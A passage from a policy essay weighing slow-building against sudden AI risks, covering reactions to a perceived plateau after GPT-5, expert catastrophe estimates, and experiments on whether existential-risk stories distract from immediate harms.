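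AI's benefits make it much harder to win support for a ban or a broad cap than for quarantine. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is among the most cautious, still expects AI to add about 0.5 percent to productivity over ten years. Fossil fuels brought enormous gains too, but a power company can replace coal with wind and sell the same electricity, while a hospital that gives up a good diagnostic tool may just get worse at diagnosis. The measures most likely to last let people keep AI's gains while preserving their ability to work without it, for example through regular practice without the tool. This practice takes time away from patients, and a minister should admit that when asking hospitals to do it.

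### Whether AI is too fast for slow risks

Some people think AI is moving so fast that no risk from it can count as slow. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made this case in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces both to an older argument that AI will start to improve itself in an "intelligence explosion", become superintelligent, and then destroy humanity because its goals differ from ours. El Louadi disputes this argument, which needs every step to hold. Models improved greatly in the following year, so sceptics can no longer rely on slow progress, but fast progress doesn't establish that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

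If the fast scenario is right, an office for future generations will achieve little, and governments should put most of their effort into preventing a sudden loss of control. If the change takes 20 years, standing institutions have time to work. Leaders don't know which scenario they face, so it would be unwise to prepare for only one.

A slow-building risk doesn't need many years to develop. A ministry could hand most of its casework to AI within 18 months through 30 small approvals. A fast-moving technology can therefore produce such risks, and it leaves less time for a review to catch them.

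Moderate harms are probably more likely to be slow than sudden, because slow harms need no breakthrough and some have already begun. The opposing view is that this holds for harms in general, but the *Prioritization* survey does not clearly support it for catastrophes, which it defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. If governments and companies took no further measures, experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 and an 18 percent chance of one from the concentration of power. The margins of error overlap widely. With cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 12 and 11 percent.

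These figures are opinions, and experts rated only the risks they knew well, so the group of experts varied from one estimate to the next. The figures also don't fully match the same experts' top concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth among those concerns. Neither ranking is a good reason to ignore slow risks or to treat them as the main danger.

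Slow risks can also make sudden ones worse, so the choice between the two is less clear-cut. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) extends this point to existential risks that do not come from AI.

### When progress seems to stall

A plateau in AI progress would show whether governments can keep working on a risk that no longer seems urgent. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects politicians to relax if new models disappoint. Companies may press for looser rules to restart growth, and people who predicted rapid change would lose credibility, which would also hurt their later proposals.

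Risks can keep growing during a halt in AI progress. Computing power gets cheaper, so progress may be abrupt once it resumes. Organisations also keep adopting existing AI, so they already depend on it when the next generation arrives. For slow-building risks, this adoption matters more than cheaper computing, because even a mediocre model can replace a skill if thousands of people use it every day.

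Something close to this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users found it underwhelming, partly because of technical faults and the sudden removal of older models. Sacks said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In *GPT-5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that people in Washington were rapidly deciding that AI would not improve much more.

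Officials had treated disappointment with one product, GPT-5, as evidence about the whole technology. Yet GPT-5 fit METR's existing trend, as Transformer noted at the time, and less than a year later the same administration used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models.

Sacks had a serious reason to think that the fear of a single dominant company looked mistaken. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and cheaper open models gave customers more choice, though he added that this could change. Competition does reduce developers' market power, but it doesn't help a hospital much if moving its records to a rival would take three years.

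The AI sceptic Gary Marcus thinks safety advocates also contributed to the backlash. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that exaggerated warnings drowned out calmer predictions and made AI companies more powerful than they deserved to be. He still wants much more work on safety, since even 10 or 20 years is not a long time to prepare. Leicht likewise advises campaigners to mention in advance that progress may plateau, and governments to build expertise that is useful whether progress is fast or slow.

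Fixed dates help in a lull because reports fall due whether or not anyone is alarmed. Some of the 20 people interviewed for the article that Obsolete excerpts worried that California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act had become vulnerable in late 2025, but SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. Triggers need more care than dates because one based only on the ability of new models would not be activated during a plateau, while one based on how many services depend on AI would keep working.

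### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Work on slow risks could draw attention away from acute ones, which may kill people sooner. Public debate has mostly raised the opposite concern, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. This complaint is right only if talk of extinction causes the hype or neglect that critics blame on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for some of the hype, which is that ChatGPT's success increased both investment and worry.

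Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the US, and the second was split evenly between the US and the UK. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes and, in later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses, so they overlap with slow-building risks but don't match them exactly.

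The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average rating, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
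| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The existential stories made people more worried about existential risks without consistently reducing their concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger third study. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

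Reading five headlines once is weak exposure compared with months of news. The main results also don't show whether stories about slow harms reduce concern about sudden ones, which is the worry here. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the finding is about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

Climate researchers have studied a similar question over a longer period. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, concern about one danger reduces concern about others. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how seriously people took climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to their own families, fell by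 only 0.1 on a five-point scale.

But although people kept their beliefs about climate change, they talked about it much less. The share of UK tweets with a recorded location that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months. Evidence from other studies is mixed, according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*. Some researchers expect worry to spread from one risk to another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this possibility with the idea that people have a finite pool of worry.

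A voter can worry about both job losses and cyberattacks, but government agendas have less room. Unrelated news reduced American disaster relief, and after 2001 terrorism drew US officials' attention away from natural disasters. Comparable evidence that slow risks displace urgent ones is hard to find, although a badly designed reporting duty could waste an institute's time.

Talking about slow risks may help build support for AI policy in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 complicates this argument because a warning of extinction did get senators to negotiate. It is too early to say whether their interest will last.

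Competition for staff is easier to manage than competition for a minister's time. Auditors, hospital managers and labour economists can do much of the work on slow risks, and few of them would otherwise be testing models for cyberattacks. Reserving staff for slow risks matters most in the AI institutes, where the same specialists may study both escaped agents and the gradual loss of visible reasoning.
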